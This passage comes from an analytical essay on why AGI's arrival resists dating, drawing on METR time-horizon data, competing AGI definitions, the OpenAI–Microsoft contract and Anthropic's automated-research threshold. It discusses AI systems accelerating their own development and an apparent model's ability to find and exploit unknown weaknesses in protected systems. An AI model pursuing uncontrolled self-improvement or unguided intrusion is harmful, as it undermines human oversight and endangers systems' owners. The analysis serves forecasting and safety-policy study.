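The interval is wide because METR had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so few of them tested a model this good. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

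Estimated arrival dates also depend on how a model does on very easy tasks. METR tried counting every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only raise the model's score, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, because the fitted curve no longer had to flatten to account for a few careless failures. The delay between reaching the 50% and 80% standards shrank from 3.4 doublings to about two. At 89 days per doubling, those failures had added nearly four months to the delay.

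The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would move every arrival date by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at 89 days per doubling. It cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so analysts know the delay between two standards better than they know either date.

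Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises steadily between 70 minutes and 12 hours, so this problem should not affect the calculation above much.

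Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and in November it added much longer ones. Better tasks will narrow the error bar but not the delay between 50% and 80%, which would exist even with perfect measurements.

How much uncertainty about the arrival date matters depends on how far off the forecast is. The CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was off by 46 months, which would have been a bad miss even if the true date had been uncertain by a year. But when people can defend arrival dates a year apart, nobody can fairly call a forecast a year too early.

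Model releases do make AI progress come in jumps. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after that model, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Anyone who had set the threshold at 8, 10 or 11 hours would have recorded the same arrival date. A model release therefore looks a little like a nuclear test, but the company chooses when to release. Lewis imagines Anthropic holding a far stronger model that it could release all at once or in a hundred small upgrades, and an index that counted changes of leader would show completely different rates of progress for the two. The jump from five hours to 12 was also only 1.3 doublings, so it could not have covered the 3.4 doublings between the two success rates.

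### More than one capability

So far C(t) has been a single number, but models have what people call "jagged" capability, meaning that their abilities are uneven compared with a person's. A model can far exceed a specialist at one task and fail at another that the specialist finds easy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an example from AI research, where OpenAI's agents pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of finished models. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models kept improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer. But METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

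METR expects AI time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizons for two kinds of task differ by a factor of 1,000, they are about ten doublings apart. Ten doublings take about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and nearly six years if it doubles every seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, to estimate that the best 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal research work, about 12 minutes. By the benchmark estimate, 12-hour tasks at 80% success had already arrived by September, sooner than even the 89-day doubling time predicted, but by the estimate for OpenAI's own work they were still almost six doublings away. Some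 of the difference comes from comparing different models, but even with the models matched the factor is 33, or five doublings. The benchmark figure is also inferred from the index, so METR's own tests might have given a different one.

When a country has several scores, someone has to decide how to combine them, and that choice can change which country arrives first. Suppose two invented countries, Arvia and Belmark, are scored on a scale where 100 is the level of a skilled person, and every score rises by one point a month.

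| | Coding | Science | Cyber | Robotics | Average | Weakest | At human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 130 | 104 | 102 | 40 | 94 | 40 | 3 of 4 |
| Belmark | 98 | 96 | 94 | 80 | 92 | 80 | 0 of 4 |

If arrival means an average score of 100, Arvia arrives in six months and Belmark in eight. If every score has to reach 100, Belmark arrives in 20 months and Arvia in 60. If three human-level scores out of four are enough, Arvia has already arrived and Belmark needs another six months. Which one arrives first therefore depends on the definition of arrival, and the gap between them ranges from two to 40 months.

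The average also depends on how the scores are weighted. Arvia leads when all the scores count equally. If robotics counts 1.2 times as much as each of the other scores, the two countries tie, and if it counts more, Belmark leads.

If one country were better at everything, any sensible rule would put it first without weights. But Arvia leads in three areas and Belmark in one, so ranking them requires deciding how much coding makes up for a lack of robotics. That depends on what the person asking cares about, so measuring the models more carefully can't settle it. The other two rules also have weights built in. Going by the weakest score gives all the weight to one area, and counting human-level scores treats Arvia's 130 in coding as no better than its 102 in cyber. If Lewis is right about scales, the average may also combine points of different sizes, since a point of coding needn't equal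 a point of robotics.

A country whose AI abilities are uneven also has a less definite arrival date. Arvia reached human level in coding 30 months ago and will reach it in robotics 60 months from now, so its four dates span seven and a half years, while Belmark's four fall within 18 months.

Real models may be easier to compare than these countries. Lewis notes that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a single index works at all. This suggests that different rules will often rank two models the same way, though they may still give different answers about whether either has reached human level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

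### If AI speeds up AI research

The best argument that AGI will have a sharp date is that growth may become much steeper, because better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that this feedback could compound very quickly now that METR has found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

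Faster growth means a smaller D in the formula, which shortens the delay in proportion. The 3.4 doublings between 50% and 80% success take 13 months if each doubling takes four months, less than a month if each takes a week, and three and a half days if each takes a day. With one-day doublings, the choice of success rate would matter about as little as the two-day confusion over the date of the first Soviet test.

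Compounding gradually draws the dates together. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, and their total stays below 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months however many there are. The table shows how long the same 3.4 doublings take, depending on how far away the lower threshold is.

| Doublings needed to reach the lower threshold | Months from now | Further delay to the higher threshold |
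|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.6 months |
| 5 | 13.4 | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 17.9 | 1.1 months |
| 15 | 19.3 | 11 days |

No real process can keep doubling like this forever, but the argument doesn't require it to. People whose definitions of AGI set the threshold far above today's models would arrive at dates close together, while people who set it near today's level would still disagree by most of a year.

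All this depends on each doubling being quicker than the last. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to hold progress at its new pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a tenfold increase in their speed produces a smaller increase in the speed of progress. If AI's growing contribution only offsets these limits, D settles at a lower value and the dates end up closer together but still separate. If it doesn't fully offset them, the dates spread out again.

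Acceleration may also be uneven. Suppose coding, science and cyber scores in Arvia and Belmark start rising by ten points a month while robotics still rises by one. Both countries now reach an average of 100 within about a month, roughly a week apart. Under the weakest-score rule, Belmark still needs 20 months and Arvia 60. The average now gives a precise date, but that date is further than before from the one the weakest score gives.

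There is some reason to expect AI to improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. Newsroom America's summary attributes much of the gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Even among software and reasoning benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times from two to six months. At those rates, ten doublings would take between 20 months and five years. Naam finds that the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

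Physical work could easily lag for years even if AI progresses very fast. An AI good enough at research might soon improve robotics and judgement too, but a robot has to move in real time and a factory takes months to build. AGI would then have a fairly sharp arrival date only if its definition were limited to work done on a computer.

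## What different definitions of AGI would count as arrival

The researchers who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" were looking for a book title. According to Huxiu, they set out in 2001 to write about machines with general ability, and wanted a new name because people by then called even spam filters artificial intelligence. They considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" before adopting the term in 2002 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had already used it in 1997. The group was naming a research goal, so it didn't need to decide when a machine would qualify.

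People have written more than 20 definitions of AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Snake Oil, 2025) sorts them by whether they define AGI by a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. Someone trying to date a rival's arrival would need different evidence for each kind.

### Impact on the world

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An observer might not need to see a rival country's models to apply this definition. They could track employment, wages and output per worker to judge whether companies there had handed most of their work to AI and were getting better results than they had from people.

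Narayanan and Kapoor like the focus on consequences, but they point out that the charter describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. In their example, an AI might have all the skills of a medical researcher and still be unable to do the job, because society shouldn't and won't let it run large experiments on patients.

Dating a rival's arrival this way can therefore produce errors in both directions. A country that builds a superb model but keeps it out of offices and hospitals would not count as having arrived, while one that builds no model might count because its companies all use a foreign one.

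The word "most" is also ambiguous. If AI outperforms people in jobs that employ 40% of a country's workers and pay 60% of its wages, AGI has arrived if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by headcount. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Two countries with identical models could therefore reach AGI years apart. What counts as valuable work also changes over time, because people move to other tasks as AI makes the old ones cheap.

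One could read the charter as saying that AGI arrives when a system could outperform people if employers let it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can know this until AI has spread through the economy, because no simulation copies real jobs well enough. They seem right that nobody can be certain before then, but a good test of realistic work still provides some evidence. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the company left it out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, its new model of September 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office work.

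### Internal workings

Other researchers define AGI by whether a system understands cause and effect, plans and learns new skills the way people do. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is the best-known attempt to judge this from behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it always turns out to be possible to build a system that passes such a test without working like a human mind internally. They set these definitions aside because they care about AI's effects.

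The choice of definition can still move the date of AGI's arrival by years, for example when definitions differ on how a model must learn. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could not learn from experience without retraining. If one user helped it work out how to use a new software library, the next user had to give it the same help. Models have since become good at writing notes and reading them later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether that was enough for AGI or whether it would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman said that as long as the system learns and adapts, it is a detail whether its memories are in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or in a scratchpad. AGI may arrive much later under a definition that requires the weights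 to change than under his.

From the outside, a model that learns may look just like one that keeps good notes, so a foreign observer would struggle to tell them apart. The observer would need the rival's designs, its weights or an informant. Some of the dates for Israel's bomb come from interviews held decades later with people who worked on the programme. Even the weights might not settle the question, since researchers find it hard to say what happens inside a model they can examine directly.

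### Behaviour in tests

Most definitions go by what a system does in tests. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels instead of a single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes their framework as separating how well a system performs (depth) from how many kinds of task it can do (breadth). A "competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system matches the top 10% of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system matches the top 1%. "Emerging" is below these levels and "superhuman" is above them. Under this scheme, a forecast that a rival will have AGI by 2028 has to specify a level, and the observer still has to choose the tasks.

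*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and proposes a score to measure this. The score covers ten areas of ability worth ten points each, and 100 points is AGI. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. The paper's scores, published in October 2025, are for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

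| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A system can reach a total of 100 only by getting full marks in every area, so the slowest area sets the arrival date. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and extending that trend in a straight line would have put AGI in early 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero over the same period, so extending its trend would have given no date.

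The definition is public, and anyone with access to a model can apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues let testers use the best evaluations available at the time, which keeps the definition current but means that two testers may give the same model different scores. The score measures human-level ability, not economic value, and leaves out physical skills. A system could therefore reach 100 before it had changed anyone's job, or beat people at most paid work while still losing points for memory. Nobody can say in advance whether a system would meet the charter's definition or reach 100 first.

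Even a fixed test can produce two results for one model. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions and measures how well it works out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), the foundation also revised five of its metrics after the launch. 吴 treats both scores as real, with the lower closer to what the model can do alone and the higher closer to what the whole system can do. If the threshold for AGI were set anywhere between 63% and 99%, Astra would reach it only with OpenAI's harness.

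Someone testing a rival's model from abroad will usually be in the same position as the foundation with its standard software, and may get less out of the model than its developer can. If so, the day they see it pass is only the latest possible date of arrival. A test can also date arrival too early, because developers can train a model to pass a well-known test without making it much use for anything else.

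If the rival releases nothing, outsiders may have little evidence to judge by. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes one example. Within days of launching Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and check it. Outsiders thus learned of the stronger model from one piece of its work, with no test scores.

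### The bomb as an "anti-analogy"

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who talk about reaching AGI have the Manhattan Project in mind, and that the comparison misleads them. They call the atomic bomb an "anti-analogy" for AGI. Building the bomb made sense as a milestone because the explosion left its builders in no doubt that they had succeeded, and because it changed the world at once, by helping to end a war and then reordering international politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to bring neither unmistakable proof of success nor immediate change, and conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

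Their claim about the bomb is true for the people who built it. For a rival watching from outside, it holds only when the test is large and someone is sampling the air, as in 1949, and it doesn't hold for Israel. They call AGI "unobservable because there is no clear capability threshold that has particular significance". Strictly, this premise holds as a claim about the lack of a natural threshold rather than about observation. Anyone can watch a score pass 90%, but nothing special happens at that point. Uranium and plutonium do have a natural threshold, since below a critical amount there is no atomic explosion.

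One possible exception is the point at which AI systems can improve AI with little human help. Growth itself might change there, so the threshold would not be arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this ability would speed up growth without limit, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, which could come long before or long after AGI.

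The claim about immediate impact is harder to judge. The first Soviet test quickly changed other people's decisions, even though it gave Moscow no large arsenal. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb four months after he announced the Soviet test. If belief alone can have that effect, a credible announcement of AGI might too, whatever the system could do.

On the economy, history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to raise productivity, because companies had to reorganise, retrain people and invent products around them. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brockman told Stratechery that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week, so adoption of the technology itself has been very fast. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But it also cites a finding that employment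 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below the expected level, and describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI that fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months. None of this looks like an overnight change, though the figure for young workers suggests that some effects do not take decades.

They apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build these models, most of them in private companies, and that is too many people to keep the methods secret. They estimated in May 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. If the benefits take decades to arrive, they argue, a lead of a few months hardly matters, and the country that puts AI to use best will gain most.

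One reply from people who think a few months could be decisive is that a lead may grow. If the leader's models speed up its research before the rival's do, a short lead turns into a long one. A year and a half after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, progress at Anthropic was found to have roughly doubled in speed, which makes this more plausible than it was then. But the lead may not last, because the rival may get the same speed-up a few months later.

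The other reply is that some uses of AI don't depend on anyone else adopting it. A company can't benefit from an AI accountant until it has reorganised its accounts department, but an attacker can use AI to break into that company straight away. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Brockman calls the time between the best developers having such abilities and attackers getting them a "Defender's Window", and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work to use that time. He thinks defence is slower than attack because defenders have to persuade executives and keep the business running. If he is right, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would make a short lead more dangerous for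 the side that is behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they don't analyse military AI, so their essay leaves out the use of AI that most resembles the bomb. Their argument is strong on economic growth but much weaker on security. Still, a decisive lead in breaking into computers would date that ability rather than AGI's arrival, because a model might have it without meeting any of the definitions above.

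### The contract that needed a date

OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, in which some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. The contract was already in place when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody could act on a declaration of AGI, so it was an exception to their claim.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new version of their agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to want an early date and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. In the announcement OpenAI did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified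 AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later they replaced the contract. Microsoft's announcement of 27 April doesn't mention AGI, and describes the payments as continuing through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms that day. Willison (2026) compared the February and April statements and took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

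| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | until AGI | ended |

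The change was part of a larger trade, so it can't be attributed only to the inability to date AGI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of them. But Microsoft gave certainty and predictability among its reasons, and a payment that ends in 2030 is more predictable than one that ends when a panel recognises AGI. The panel never had to rule, so we don't know whether experts could have agreed on a date with billions of dollars at stake.

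### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause had gone. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people might look back in a few years and pick Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he made no declaration and replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the reporter's question and Brockman's answer from The New Stack.

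Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Constantin's headline the same day, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), left out these qualifications. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman was vaguer about the date, saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

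He could use the word loosely because nothing depended on it any longer. Under the October 2025 terms he would have had to be more careful, since a declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel.

His colleagues used the term differently. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Huxiu counts three answers from OpenAI executives: one expected AGI by the end of the year, another put it at about 80% complete, and Brockman described it as a spiritual concept.

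A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, so he was not a neutral judge. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited as evidence, said that Astra was meaningful progress but that the foundation was not claiming it was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on the term "proto-AGI". Siegler thought that AGI was a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

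Hardly any of these people disputed Astra's test results, but they disagreed about whether the results amounted to AGI. As AGI Society points out, neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Johnson doesn't think Astra is AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but that objection would also apply to a much better model. Truman didn't have to explain what an atomic explosion was when he announced the Soviet one in 1949.

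### If AGI had arrived, would anyone dispute it?

Huxiu draws a conclusion from the quarrel itself. If AI had really crossed the threshold, the dispute would have ended, so the size of the disagreement shows that AGI hasn't arrived. Many people find this natural, and it is worth taking apart. These three statements can't all be true:

- Everyone would recognise AGI once it arrived.
- AGI has arrived.
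- People disagree about whether it has arrived.

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Huxiu holds that everyone would recognise AGI, so it has to conclude that AGI has not arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor considered a similar disagreement in 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen said that he knew AGI when he saw it and had seen it in o3, while others saw only a marginal improvement. They gave up the idea that people would recognise AGI. Brockman has given it up too. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would agree on, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He can therefore think that AGI may be here while people are still arguing about it.

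How much a dispute over AGI's arrival proves depends on how likely the dispute would be if AGI had arrived and if it hadn't. Suppose someone initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, and expects a dispute with 95% probability if AGI hasn't arrived. If they think a real arrival would leave only a 10% chance of dispute, seeing a dispute should raise their confidence that AGI hasn't arrived to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If they think people would still argue about definitions after a real arrival, and put the chance of dispute in that case at 90%, their confidence should rise only to about 51%.

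Argument over when something arrived is a good sign that it hasn't arrived if people agreed beforehand on what counts, everyone can see the evidence and denial is hard. The first Soviet test met these conditions once the results were available. Israel's bomb didn't, and anyone using the same reasoning would have concluded from decades of argument over dates that Israel had no nuclear weapons.

Continuing dispute over whether AGI has arrived is fair evidence that AI hasn't met the strictest definitions. An AI that outdid people at everything, including physical work and whatever Walsh's eight-year-old can do, would satisfy every definition in use and leave critics with no objections. But the dispute is almost no evidence about the more lenient definitions, since a model could have met those long ago while people who hold stricter ones went on objecting.

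Outsiders couldn't tell from a lack of public dispute whether a rival had reached AGI. They can't argue about a model they have never heard of, so a secret arrival might cause no dispute for months. If the rival announced AGI, foreign governments and companies would have their own reasons to exaggerate or downplay the claim, and few of them could test the system.

Brockman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects that people will be able to judge better in hindsight. But Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom 吴 quotes, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into growth already under way that people won't find a turning point even in hindsight.

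## Thresholds that developers set for their own models

OpenAI's president gave reporters no threshold to check when he welcomed them to "the AGI era" in September 2026. But AI developers do set thresholds in their safety policies, which set out how they will test their own models and how they will respond to the results. These thresholds are about the most favourable case for dating an AI milestone, because the company writes the criteria in advance and the people who apply them can examine unreleased models and internal records.

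A typical policy lists model abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each ability, the company describes a level that would require stronger safeguards and tests new models against it. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

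A company can sometimes show that a model has crossed a threshold, but at other times it just can't rule that out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. It had ruled out the danger for earlier models but couldn't for this one.

If the tests are sound, the crossing falls somewhere between the last model the company could clear and the first it can show is past the threshold. That period gets longer once models pass every test. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, complained after an earlier Anthropic release that all the company's tests of research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore had very little evidence to rule out a dramatic speed-up in AI research. Wijk didn't conclude that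 one was happening, and he suspected that staff were overestimating how much AI helped them.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways, both of which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. It has several conditions:

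- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling.
- The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

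This threshold is much more precise than any announcement of AGI, but it still requires Anthropic to judge what would have happened without AI. Measuring a pace also takes several models over several months, so even perfect data would date a change of pace only roughly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but had not yet doubled its pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

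*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic was less sure. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%.

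In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about the previous risk report, from February, concluding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

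### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also made its own estimate, which it published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

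The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, which are that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

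These ranges are wide enough to make any date very uncertain. If the speed-up rose by 0.1 a month, it would take 17 months to go from 1.3 to 3. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If that progress had been a fifth faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would count as only about 1.6 under the policy.

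METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. This bears on the policy's last condition, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

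Some much larger figures for AI's effect at Anthropic measure other things. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated that such an increase implies researchers' total output at least doubled, if the code was as good as before. In informal polls on Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

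Cotra shows how a twelvefold speed-up for researchers could fit with a twofold speed-up in progress. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplies half the growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, which gives a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The staff's figure of 12 is close to that, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

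### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic discussed the threshold in its prospectus as it prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had happened before. On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

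| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, in its risk report | not met; speed-up below two |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in its first amendment | "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR | plausibly met by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra, giving a personal view | already met |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model does not meet it, though that is uncertain |
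| 10 November | Anthropic, in its second amendment | met, on expected progress |

Zinner points out that the last two rows are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. A company also has good reason to let expectations count, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If the company waited for the trend, it would put its safeguards in place late.

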